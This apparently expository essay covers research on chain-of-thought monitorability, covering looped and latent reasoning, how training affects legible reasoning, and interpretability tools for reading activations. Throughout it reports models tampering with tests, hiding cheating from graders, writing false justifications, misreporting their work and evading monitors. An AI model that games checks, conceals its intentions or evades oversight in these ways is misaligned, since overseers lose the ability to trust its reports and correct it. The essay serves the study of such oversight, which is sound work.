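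Wang and colleagues propose using a few parallel runs here too. On four solutions averaging 420 tokens, three runs reproduced the stored activations to within about 1.2% and gave the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions. If this works in practice, reinforcement learning would no longer be much of a barrier to feedback between tokens. They say they have not tested it in actual training, and they checked only four solutions, which were much shorter than the chains of thousands of tokens that reasoning models write.

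Looped transformers don't have this problem, because they write each token before they start on the next. But according to *LoopRPT* (2026), the usual reinforcement learning methods work on the tokens a model writes, so they give less direct guidance to the reasoning a looped model does inside the loop. This can't be a complete barrier, since Gao and colleagues trained Loopie on maths problems with reinforcement learning at large scale. Loopie also still writes out its reasoning.

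### Invented tokens and repeated drafts

*Thinking Without Words* (2026) takes a simpler approach, adding new tokens to the vocabulary of an already trained model and training it to reason in short sequences of them. A warm-up stage teaches the model to produce the tokens and makes them somewhat useful, and reinforcement learning then improves the sequences. These were up to twelve times shorter than written reasoning, with similar performance.

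This abstract chain of thought avoids the difficulty with parallel training because only tokens go back into the model. A developer can process a recorded chain all at once, as with ordinary text, and doesn't have to repeat the pretraining. For a company that only wants to cut the cost of reasoning, it may be more practical than Coconut. A monitor could still record every token, but it would have no way to look up what the tokens mean. The twelvefold gain is also the best case, and a gain from one round of fine-tuning may not carry over to a frontier model's long tasks.

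A text diffusion model feeds its whole draft back into the network. *LoopFormer* (Jeddi, Ciccone and Taati, 2026) describes diffusion as a loop in which the same network repeatedly cleans up its own output. This can produce an answer faster than an ordinary model does, but with more computation. Suppose a model drafts an answer of 1,000 tokens and revises it 50 times. It needs 50 runs in sequence where an ordinary model needs 1,000, so the user waits much less. But if every run covers all 1,000 positions, the network processes 50,000 positions in total, compared with about 1,000 for an ordinary model that stores its earlier activations.

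Google described its diffusion model, Gemini Diffusion, as an experimental research model in 2025, according to the references in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025). Whether diffusion can match ordinary models with the same training compute is less clear than it is for looping. Geiping and colleagues tried to make Huginn's loop more like diffusion by adding fresh noise on every run, but this didn't help.

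### The claim that looping saves 50% to 90%

Press coverage has credited looping with saving 50% to 90% of compute. The published comparisons don't support this:

| Model | Parameters | What repeats | Compared with | Result | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | Four layers, 32 times on average | Same network, one run | 9–10% against 2% on school maths | About nine times as much |
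| Ouro | 2.6 billion | All layers, four times | Ordinary models up to 12 billion | About equal | Similar per token |
| Loopie | 20 billion (2 billion active) | Each layer, twice | Ordinary model, 30 billion (3 billion active) | Higher average on eight tests | Same training time, 42% more computation per token |
| *SMELT* | Up to 54 billion | Middle half of layers, twice | Ordinary model of the same size | Equal text prediction | 6.8–18% less in training |
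| Full-bandwidth transformer | 1 billion | Final activations go to the next token | Ordinary model, twice the text | Within a point on four tests | About a quarter less in training |

The figure would be about right for memory, because a model that runs its layers twice needs half as many distinct layers to reach the same depth, and one that runs them ten times needs a tenth. The figure may come from mistaking a saving in parameters for a saving in compute.

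It could also refer to written tokens. Coconut used about a tenth of the usual tokens on its logic test, and a chain that is twelve times shorter has 92% fewer tokens. But neither result comes from a looped transformer, and a looped model uses more compute for each token it writes. If a model runs all its layers twice, it has to write half as many tokens to use the same compute as the same model run once. To save 50% it would have to write a quarter as many, and to save 90% a twentieth. No looped model in the table has shown such a reduction. Mint makes a vaguer claim, that models could be cheaper to run if they disclosed less about how they worked. The results with invented tokens support that claim better than the results with loops.

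*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every loop adds to the time a user waits for each token. Each loop normally also increases memory use, because the model stores separate activations for each loop and each earlier token. Sharing this storage between loops would reduce memory use, but the evidence on how it affects performance is mixed. Huginn did no worse in a conversation test when it had storage for only four loops, whereas the developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, the small model with two loops, found that sharing made it worse and released the version without sharing.

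### How many loops are worth running

Loop counts are hard to compare because models loop through different numbers of layers. Huginn's 32 loops through four layers amount to 128 layers of computation, while Ouro's larger version reaches 192 with four loops through 48 layers.

Most of the evidence favours a small number of loops for large models. Gao and colleagues compared small models that ran each layer several times with models that had that many times as many layers, and found that looping helped most when each layer ran twice. They argue that when the training budget is fixed, the compute needed for more loops does more good elsewhere. Raschka reports that the Nanbeige developers reached the same conclusion after finding that a third loop improved their model slightly but made training slower and less stable. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives a formula in which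 looping acts like extra parameters, but only up to a limit.

Astral Codex Ten argues that OpenAI wouldn't loop a model a thousand times because, with a fixed amount of compute, every extra loop leaves less for written reasoning. A developer therefore has to balance compute per token against the number of tokens the model can write.

The strongest evidence for using more loops comes from *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026), which trained a mixture-of-experts model with 1.7 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens. Nine loops worked best, raising the model's average score from 42.4% without looping to 47.7%. But nine loops through 1.7 billion parameters amount to running about 15 billion parameters, and an ordinary model of that size might have scored higher. *Parcae*'s formula also gives some reason to expect the best number of loops to rise as training budgets grow, at least when the model can't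 get bigger.

Two or three loops look like the best choice on present evidence for a developer who can choose the model's size. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because even *SMELT*'s largest model is probably small by frontier standards, and companies don't publish such experiments on their best models. If the gain at the frontier is also around 10% or 20%, looping would be useful to a company but probably not essential.

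### Adding loops after training

Greenblatt and Shlegeris worried that a company could train a model with a few loops and later increase the number. Whether that works depends on how the company trained the model. Geiping and colleagues picked a random number of loops for each training step, usually below 32 but occasionally far above it, so Huginn learned to work with many different numbers. It still worked with 64 loops, but how much the extra loops helped depended on the task. On a test of common sense, eight loops were nearly enough to reach its best score. On a set of difficult science questions, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when given only the question, but kept improving up to about 32 when also given 25 to 50 worked examples.

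Even so, extra loops didn't replace written reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested Huginn on the school maths problems without letting it write out its reasoning, and gave it more loops instead. It solved far fewer than the 25% to 38% it had solved with written reasoning. The paper also found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning inside the loop, though its methods could have missed it.

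Adding loops to a model trained without them works poorly unless the model is trained further. Digisensus, a company in Vilnius, tried running a few middle layers two or three times in two open models, with 27 billion and 125 billion parameters. None of the dozens of settings it tested improved accuracy on a broad knowledge test by more than chance. The paper Digisensus set out to extend had found gains of 2.6 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters and at most 1.1 points for one with 30 billion, so the method seems to stop working as models grow.

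Adding loops to a finished model can improve it considerably if the model gets some retraining. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) added loops to several finished models during fine-tuning. A model with 2 billion parameters averaged 64.1 on seven maths and coding tests with loops, against 52.1 with ordinary fine-tuning, in a comparison at what the paper calls twice the compute. The method also improved every test result for models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. In a smaller model, the gains levelled off after five loops, and three gave the best return. A company could therefore add a few loops to a model it already has, but nothing published suggests that adding hundreds would help much.

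After training a looped model like Huginn, a company could change the loop's starting state as well as the number of loops. Huginn's loop normally starts from random numbers at every token, but Geiping and colleagues found that it could start from the previous token's final state instead. The model then reached its answer one or two loops sooner, without retraining. This change carried hidden state from token to token, although Huginn's developers had trained it to loop only over depth. A rule that allows looping but forbids passing activations between tokens would therefore have to cover how a company runs its models as well as how it trains them.

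## How scale and outcome-based training change written reasoning

A chain of thought can become less useful to a monitor even if the developer never loops a layer or feeds an activation back into the network. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang et al., OpenAI, December 2025) lists several reasons to expect this. Larger models may rely less on written steps. Developers may penalise long reasoning, which teaches models to compress it. They may also put pressure on the wording during training, intentionally or not.

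A coding agent that has to repair a program may find that it could change the tests instead. A larger model may work this out within a single forward pass and write nothing about it. Outcome-based training rewards the agent when the tests pass, regardless of its written reasoning, so private shorthand that works earns the same reward as English. If the developer also grades the reasoning and penalizes any mention of changing the tests, the agent can earn a higher reward either by giving up the idea or by no longer mentioning it.

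A length penalty can shorten a model's written reasoning even when this lowers accuracy. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point and each token of reasoning subtracts 0.0001. A chain of 2,000 tokens that leads to the right answer 90% of the time scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average. A chain of 500 tokens that does so 80% of the time scores 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75, so training favours the shorter chain. Cutting sentences that contribute little to the answer raises the score most, and these may well include remarks about why the model chose one method over another.

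### Measuring monitorability as models change

To find out whether training has reduced monitorability, researchers have to compare models that misbehave at different rates. Many common scores are unsuitable for this. Guan and colleagues cite F1, which combines the share of real cases a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

A monitor's F1 score can fall when the model cheats less, even if the monitor is no worse. For example, a monitor might catch 99% of cheating and clear 99% of honest runs. If 1,000 of 2,000 runs involve cheating, it raises 990 correct alarms and 10 false ones, for an F1 of 0.99. If only 20 involve cheating, it raises about 20 correct alarms and 20 false ones, and its F1 drops to about 0.66. Its g-mean², the score that OpenAI later used for Astra, is 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98 in both cases, compared with 0.25 for a monitor that guesses at random.

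Guan and colleagues built a suite that, by OpenAI's count, has 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some, the researchers add something to the prompt, such as a warning that OpenAI won't release a model with advanced hacking knowledge, and ask the monitor whether this changed the answer. They tell the monitor that the model saw the addition even in runs where it didn't, so the monitor has to judge from what the model wrote. Other evaluations use maths and physics problems that have only a few valid solutions. When the model answers correctly, the monitor looks for evidence that it followed one of those solutions. In other tasks, the outcome shows that the model misbehaved. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the tests pass, the model must have tampered with them.

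Guan and colleagues included many evaluations that involve no misbehaviour because a well-behaved model provides too few examples of cheating to measure. They hope a monitor's success on neutral questions will indicate how well it would catch cheating, and the scores of current models give this some support.

With GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, most of the tested models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer chains of thought generally gave higher scores, and monitors given only the chain of thought did much better than those given only actions and answers. Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability "even at the current frontier scale".

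The tests would probably have detected serious damage, because they detected the loss that resulted when Guan and colleagues deliberately trained some models with rewards that put pressure on the chain of thought. An overall score can still hide losses on particular tasks, and the finding applies to the amount and kind of reinforcement learning that OpenAI was using in 2025.

Model size mattered more, since a small model with a long chain could be easier to monitor than an equally capable larger one with a short chain. The researchers also asked models follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning the model wrote in reply. This improved monitorability substantially in many of the environments, although they call the finding preliminary.

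### Changes in wording and content

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains that developers usually train a model to imitate long written solutions before they start outcome-based training. This teaches the model to write readable reasoning, but the wording can drift once training rewards only results.

Arun Jose (2025) found signs of the resulting drift in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which covers 14 models. All except the Claude models produced some reasoning that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, then wrote the final answer in readable prose. Their reasoning was less legible on harder questions. When Jose made models answer using only the legible parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts helped them answer correctly. But when models attempted the same questions repeatedly, the less legible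 attempts were no more likely to succeed. The illegible text may therefore be partly a leftover from training rather than an efficient private language.

Outcome-based training doesn't always make chains of thought hard to read. The five models that Emmons and colleagues tested wrote almost perfectly legible chains, although including only problems the models solved may have excluded some of the worst text. Guan and colleagues point out that odd grammar impairs monitoring only if it hides information the monitor needs, which would lower their scores. Reinforcement learning barely changed those scores, so any drift in the writing of the OpenAI models they studied had probably done little practical harm by the end of 2025.

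Reinforcement learning can make chains of thought more monitorable without being designed to, which is the "free gift" in the 2026 paper's title. The paper found that this tends to happen early in training and depends heavily on the data, with varied problems and instruction-following examples both helping. But the gain came mainly from the model giving less varied responses and paying more attention to the prompt. The paper found little sign that the model relied more on its written reasoning, so the improvement may not carry over to tasks that a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

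An outcome reward can also make a readable chain of thought misleading. Exame describes an experiment in which Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and left out the hint. Ordinary training can reward wrong answers by accident, such as when a badly written test passes a program that doesn't work. The model then learns a shortcut, and the reward doesn't train it to explain the shortcut honestly.

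### When training grades the reasoning

Some developers have tried to use the chain of thought to stop cheating during training. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* reports on a 2025 OpenAI experiment in which GPT-4o monitored a more capable reasoning model and caught it cheating many times. In one case, the model had to work around a missing data-analysis library, so it built an empty imitation of the library and replaced 19 project files with dummies until every test passed. When the researchers penalised the model for writing plans to cheat in its chain of thought, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

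*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a similar case. Google used a small training run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate how training affects the chain of thought. During the run, features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words associated with cheating became 61% less common. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

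If the number of cheating solutions also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 0.364 × 126 ≈ 46, roughly four times as many. The model still mentioned almost two thirds of its cheating, so a monitor would have had many cases to find. But a developer who judged progress by what the model wrote would have thought cheating was becoming less common. In a comparable run after Google hid the thoughts, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This makes the grading the most likely cause of the decline in mentions, although the comparison involves only one pair of small runs.

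A developer can apply such pressure by accident, by passing the whole transcript to software that should see only the answer. OpenAI's statement that it was "fairly confident" it had put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain is therefore weaker than a guarantee, since it depends on how well the company has checked a complicated training system.

Hiding the chain of thought from the grader doesn't remove all the pressure on it either. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) penalised models only for their outputs, and the models still learned to write less revealing reasoning. The researchers identify two causes. One is the spillover from answers to reasoning that Korbak and colleagues had warned about. The other is that innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking answer more likely, because each token depends on the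 ones before it. When such an answer earns a reward, training also reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* proposes that grading a model's chain of thought does harm when the model can't earn high reward for both its output and its chain while writing what it is really doing. Suppose a model has to report the final state of a coin after a series of flips. If it earns extra reward for tracking the coin in writing, the tracking also helps it get the right answer, so the two rewards support each other. But if a model is rewarded for inserting a hidden weakness into code and loses reward for mentioning the weakness, it earns the most by not mentioning it. The rule held in experiments with several pairs of rewards in these two settings.

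Developers can't easily tell in advance which of these situations they are in. They usually intend the output reward to favour honest work, and it conflicts with the reward for clean reasoning only when the model has found a shortcut they don't know about, which is when they most need the chain of thought.

Further training can partly restore monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, started with three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on artificial documents. They added a training stage that rewards a chain for being informative about the model's own output, measured by mutual information. Roughly speaking, if a reader would give an answer a 25% chance before seeing the chain and a 100% chance afterwards, the chain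 has supplied log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits of information about it.

Monitorability improved in all three models. The extra stage also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged chains. The method needs neither labelled examples nor a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular grader. But a chain can let a reader predict the answer well and still give the wrong reasons for it. In the hint experiment, a reader who saw a false argument for the wrong answer would be able to predict exactly which answer was coming. The results show that later training can reverse some kinds of monitorability loss, but not whether it would reveal a motive the model had learned to leave out.

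### Reinforcement learning and control over the chain

Before Astra, the evidence on CoT controllability also suggested that reinforcement learning was fairly harmless. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and several universities published CoT-Control, the test suite that OpenAI later used on Astra. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes one example, in which the model has to reason through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome".

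Most models were very bad at this. DeepSeek R1 complied 0.1% of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.2%. Models would write that they had broken the instruction and then break it again. The Decoder gives the best score as 36.1%, while Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives it as about 15.4%. Both are well below Astra's 60.9% on the chains that OpenAI reported.

OpenAI found that larger models had more control over their chains of thought, and that training after pretraining and longer reasoning both reduced this control. The Decoder reports that it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. At that point, a reader could reasonably have concluded that scale was the problem and that outcome-based training counteracted it. OpenAI judged that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time, but recommended continued testing.

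### OpenAI's November 2026 study

Pachocki and colleagues reached a less comfortable conclusion in a study that OpenAI published on 10 November 2026. They examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect no-CoT capability and CoT controllability. According to Инк, the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Korbak, one of its fifteen authors, did the work before he left OpenAI.

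Researchers have found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve models' ability to reason without writing out their steps. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase models' control over what they write. The researchers infer from these results that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

The measure of pretraining is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text that it has not seen before. OpenAI tracks its logarithm, also called cross-entropy loss. If the model gives the correct next token probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on over N tokens, then

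log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports scores from OpenAI of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to solve long-standing maths problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

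Most of these small gains have to come from hard tokens, because the model already predicted the easy ones well. Books and websites often give the result of a calculation or an argument without the steps that led to it. To predict the result well, a model has to work out the missing steps within a forward pass. A developer therefore can't easily improve either prediction or unwritten reasoning without getting some improvement in the other.

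In the dispute over Astra, OpenAI's September statement that architecture wasn't the cause covered only controllability, although The Stack applied it to monitorability as a whole. The November study supports only the narrower claim, because it links architecture to no-CoT capability, and a model that needs to write less will often write less. Critics of looping were right that design can matter, but the study also links pretraining to no-CoT capability, which supports Raschka and Pachocki's view that ordinary progress reduces the need for written reasoning.

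Reinforcement learning could increase controllability because developers train agents to follow detailed instructions in everything they write to users, tools and other agents. Pachocki argued in September that the boundary between this text and the reasoning has blurred. A model that gets much better at following instructions in one kind of text may also get better at it in the other, even if no grader reads its chain of thought. This would be the same kind of spillover from outputs to reasoning that Drori and colleagues found, though here the model would learn a skill and not necessarily a habit of hiding things.

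Model-generated data has received less attention. Developers increasingly train new models on text written by older ones, which can include worked solutions, conversations and examples of following instructions. A new model may learn from this text what a model's reasoning usually looks like and how to vary it. *Astra is hard to monitor* criticised OpenAI's September explanation for ignoring changes in the pretraining data, which may now contain many descriptions of AI companies reading chains of thought. People wrote most of those descriptions, so this is a separate concern, but both concerns depend on what a model learns about its own reasoning from text. Developers can filter their training data, but forgoing better pretraining would make their models less capable.

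### What the two proxies leave out

Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. No-CoT capability indicates how much reasoning a model could leave out, but not how much it will. Many of the most useful admissions in chains of thought may come from habit, since a model doesn't have to write "let's cheat" to cheat. Training could remove such habits without changing what the model can do without a chain of thought.

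Similarly, a model with high controllability won't necessarily hide a plan. Avoiding the word "chromosome" requires some control over wording, but hiding a plan also requires the model to recognize what would reveal it and be inclined to hide it. According to Инк, the study found that models with higher controllability were no better at evading monitors in some tests.

The scores of individual models also show that a chain of thought can be hard for the model to control and still leave out important information. DeepSeek R1 had almost no control over its chain in the CoT-Control tests and couldn't follow a simple instruction about what to leave out, yet it usually failed to mention a hint that had changed its answer. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, has more control than any current model, and that Gemini models in general have more than OpenAI's. Nobody noticed at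 the time because CoT-Control didn't exist yet. These differences make it unlikely that controllability simply follows general capability, and suggest that something in how each company trains its models matters a good deal.

Neither proxy accounts for the monitor. Exame reports on an AISI test in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of simulated security exercises where GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or explain the result. AISI warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. A monitor may also accept a plausible explanation for something it would otherwise have questioned. Nobody could have predicted from either proxy that the full chain would make this monitor worse. The result also differs from most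 of Guan and colleagues' tests, where monitors that saw everything generally did best.

The case for expecting a decline is still stronger than these objections might suggest. The two proxies measure whether a model could do without honest written reasoning, and both suggest that models are becoming more able to. OpenAI's direct tests of Astra also found a decline. The proxies are most useful as early warnings, because researchers can measure them before a model misbehaves.

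### Why two OpenAI studies disagree on reinforcement learning

OpenAI reported in March that reinforcement learning lowered controllability and in November that it can raise controllability, but both results could be correct.

Chain length probably explains part of the difference. Reinforcement learning on hard problems teaches models to write longer chains, and an instruction is harder to follow throughout a longer chain. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of following an instruction through any given 100 tokens. Its chance of following the instruction throughout a 500-token chain is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. For 5,000 tokens, it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If reinforcement learning lengthens the chain this much, controllability falls about tenfold even though the model has the same control over each passage.

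For Astra, OpenAI grouped the results by chain length, which removes most of this effect. Astra also writes shorter chains than its predecessor. A test that ignored length would therefore make early reinforcement learning look more protective than it was, and make Astra look even more controllable than it is at a given length. But length can't fully explain Astra's higher compliance, because Astra complied far more often than Sol even in chains of similar length.

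Training has probably changed as well. The models in the March study were mostly from 2025, when developers trained largely on problems with checkable answers. This rewards a model for solving the problem but not for following instructions about its reasoning. OpenAI says Astra was its first model whose controllability rose during reinforcement learning. Newer training emphasizes long tasks in which an agent has to follow instructions and communicate with others, and it starts from models with better pretraining. Either change could have reversed the effect.

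A developer could test these explanations fairly easily by training copies of one pretrained model, some on maths problems alone and others on agent tasks, and comparing their compliance at equal chain lengths throughout training. Until someone publishes such a test, the March result reliably describes older models but gives little reason to expect that more reinforcement learning will keep controllability low.

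### Training or scale

The history of OpenAI's models suggests which cause has mattered more. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the company's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of its progress in that period came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and made a huge leap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

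OpenAI relied most on outcome-based training in the first period, yet Guan and colleagues found no material decline in monitorability at the end of 2025, and GPT-5.2 had almost no control over its reasoning. The sharp rise in controllability and the decline in monitorability both came after pretraining had started to improve. This suggests that outcome-based training alone is not enough to ruin the chain of thought. It also fits the view that scale is the larger cause, as long as scale means better pretraining in general and not just more parameters.

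The timing suggests a link but does not prove one, because OpenAI also changed its reinforcement learning, data and, according to The Information, architecture between GPT-5.2 and Astra. The perplexity figures also have problems. Mowshowitz notes that scores can differ because models split text into tokens differently, and reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI scaling, suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

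Outcome-based training is also partly responsible for the written reasoning that people now worry about losing. It taught models to reason at length, and longer chains of thought have generally been easier to monitor. Its clearest harm so far is occasional illegibility, which varies greatly between developers. In controlled experiments, the worst effects came from rewards that acted on the chain of thought, directly or through the output, or from rewards for wrong answers. Developers have some control over all of these, since they can keep the chain of thought away from graders, drop length penalties and fix broken tests.

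It has much less control over the effect of better pretraining. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki expects OpenAI's models to reach a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, and he thinks AI-assisted research could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He also expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well. The first models after Astra are consistent with this. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

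## Reading the internals of large and sparse models

If models write out less of their reasoning, overseers could try to read their activations instead. Activations are unlabelled numbers, but researchers now have several ways to translate them, including one that turns them into English sentences. To replace a readable chain of thought, such a method would have to show what a model is planning, reliably enough for people to act on it and with little enough computation to run on long tasks.

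### Many concepts in the same numbers

A network needs to represent far more concepts than it has numbers in its activations, so it spreads each concept over many numbers and uses every number for many concepts. Researchers call this superposition, and it makes activations hard to read. Reading them would be fairly easy if each number stood for one concept, so that one number was high for French text and another for computer code.

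Each concept has a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers that the network adds to the activations when the concept is present. Suppose a network has only two numbers but needs three concepts: French, code and sadness. It could use the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To check for a concept, a reader multiplies the activations by its direction, number by number, and adds the results. If only French is present, the activations are (1, 0). The check gives 1 for French and −0.5 for the other two, and the reader can treat negative results as zero. If the text is French and sad, the activations are (0.5, −0.87), and the check gives only 0.5 for French and 0.5 for sadness. If all three concepts are present, their directions cancel out and the activations are (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them.

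Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at once. Real networks have thousands of numbers at each position, which leaves room for a great many directions that barely interfere with each other. But researchers don't know these directions in advance and can't find them by looking at one number at a time. In the example, a first number of 0.5 could mean slightly French, French with code or French with sadness.

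### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

A probe avoids most of this problem by testing for a single property, and once trained it takes almost no compute to run. But it can detect only what someone thought to look for, so it is of little use against kinds of plans nobody has foreseen.

A sparse autoencoder is a fairly simple network that looks for all the directions at once. It rebuilds a model's activations by adding together directions from a long list, of which it may use only a few at a time. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the list fills up with directions that the model often uses. Researchers work out what a direction means by reading the texts in which it is most active. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that this method found directions for distinct reasoning behaviours, and that strengthening or weakening them changed how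 a model reasoned without retraining.

A sparse autoencoder can miss concepts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nobody can predict which ones, and that it is sometimes difficult to work out what a direction means. The method also describes what is present at one point in the network, but not how it got there.

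Researchers use circuit tracing to fill in the connections, by estimating how much each direction affects the final output and drawing the strongest effects as a graph. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to find out why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. They gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The graph showed that a direction for "ends in 91" was already active while the model was reading the question, and that it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The model had evidently worked out the answer before using the tool, but its reply didn't show this. Each graph explains only one output, however, and can't include concepts that the sparse autoencoder has missed.

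### Reading activations as single words

A language model's last step converts the top layer's activations into a score for every token. The logit lens turns a lower layer's activations into words by applying the same step to them, as if that layer were the last.

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tested the logit lens on a 70-billion-parameter model that they had trained to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The lens recovered the plain English from the activations, most accurately in the middle-to-late layers, and an automated procedure then reconstructed whole chains with substantial accuracy. This is encouraging in case written reasoning drifts away from English, because a model may still use familiar concepts internally after its wording has changed.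 However, ROT-13 is a very simple code in which each coded word matches one English word. A private shorthand that developed during long reinforcement learning might have no such translation.

The logit lens also assumes that all layers use the same directions for the same concepts, so it often produces nonsense in earlier layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a correction called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations would change the top layer's activations, at the same position and at later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand texts to get a table of numbers, J. If h stands for the activations and W for the model's last step, the lens calculates

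token probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Because of the averaging, the top words are those that the activations would make the model likely to say in general, now or later, even if it never says them in this text.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for instance, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the output. In other texts, it showed that the model had detected a bug in code or had identified search results as an attempt to manipulate it. In safety tests, it sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had detected that it was being tested. A monitor reading only the output would have had no reason to doubt the test result, but removing these concepts from the activations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model hadn't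 otherwise shown.

The paper argues that these unspoken words work like a global workspace, a small shared store that some neuroscientists believe the brain uses for deliberate thought. Anthropic reports that when researchers kept Claude from using this part of its activations, it still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but could no longer do more complex reasoning. If this holds generally, an elaborate hidden plan would probably have to pass through the part of the network that the lens can read, though a harmful action that took little thought might not have to.

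The lens covers only concepts that fit into a single token. Its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and most of what the model represents lies outside the workspace. Its output is a list of words without grammar. In a model that Anthropic had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". An overseer who saw these words would have reason to look more closely, but would not learn from them what the trick was.

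### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, produce full sentences. The method uses two copies of the model that researchers want to study:

1. The first copy receives the activations from one position in a text and writes a description of them in a few short paragraphs.
2. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations.
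3. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction, and teaches the second copy to reconstruct better.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of always guessing the average activations)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. The Anthropic models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions leave out a fair amount.

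This procedure doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. Some early runs without this step produced garbled text that the second copy could still use. Once the step was added, the descriptions stayed in English, and paraphrasing them or translating them into French barely lowered the score. This suggests that the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

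Anthropic has used the method to check models before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. According to the descriptions, the model was thinking about how to mislead the task's grader, but nothing it wrote mentioned this.

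The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was in a test. They sampled 50 positions from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, they found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned the test in writing. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%, which came from two sessions about designing tests. But in a test designed to tempt the model to blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than the model expressed in writing, partly because 50 positions are a small sample of a long response. Even the positions right next to the written remark showed no sign of awareness. Finding no signs with this method is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed a test.

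In a harder trial, the researchers gave an AI investigator a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in how developers grade models. The model's habits included adding chocolate to recipes because it had learned that graders liked this. Sparse autoencoders helped the investigator find individual habits but not the reason behind them. With natural language autoencoders, the investigator could find the reason even without access to the model's training data. This result depended on which layer the researchers used. At a layer two thirds of the way up the model, the descriptions no longer mentioned the flaws in grading as such.

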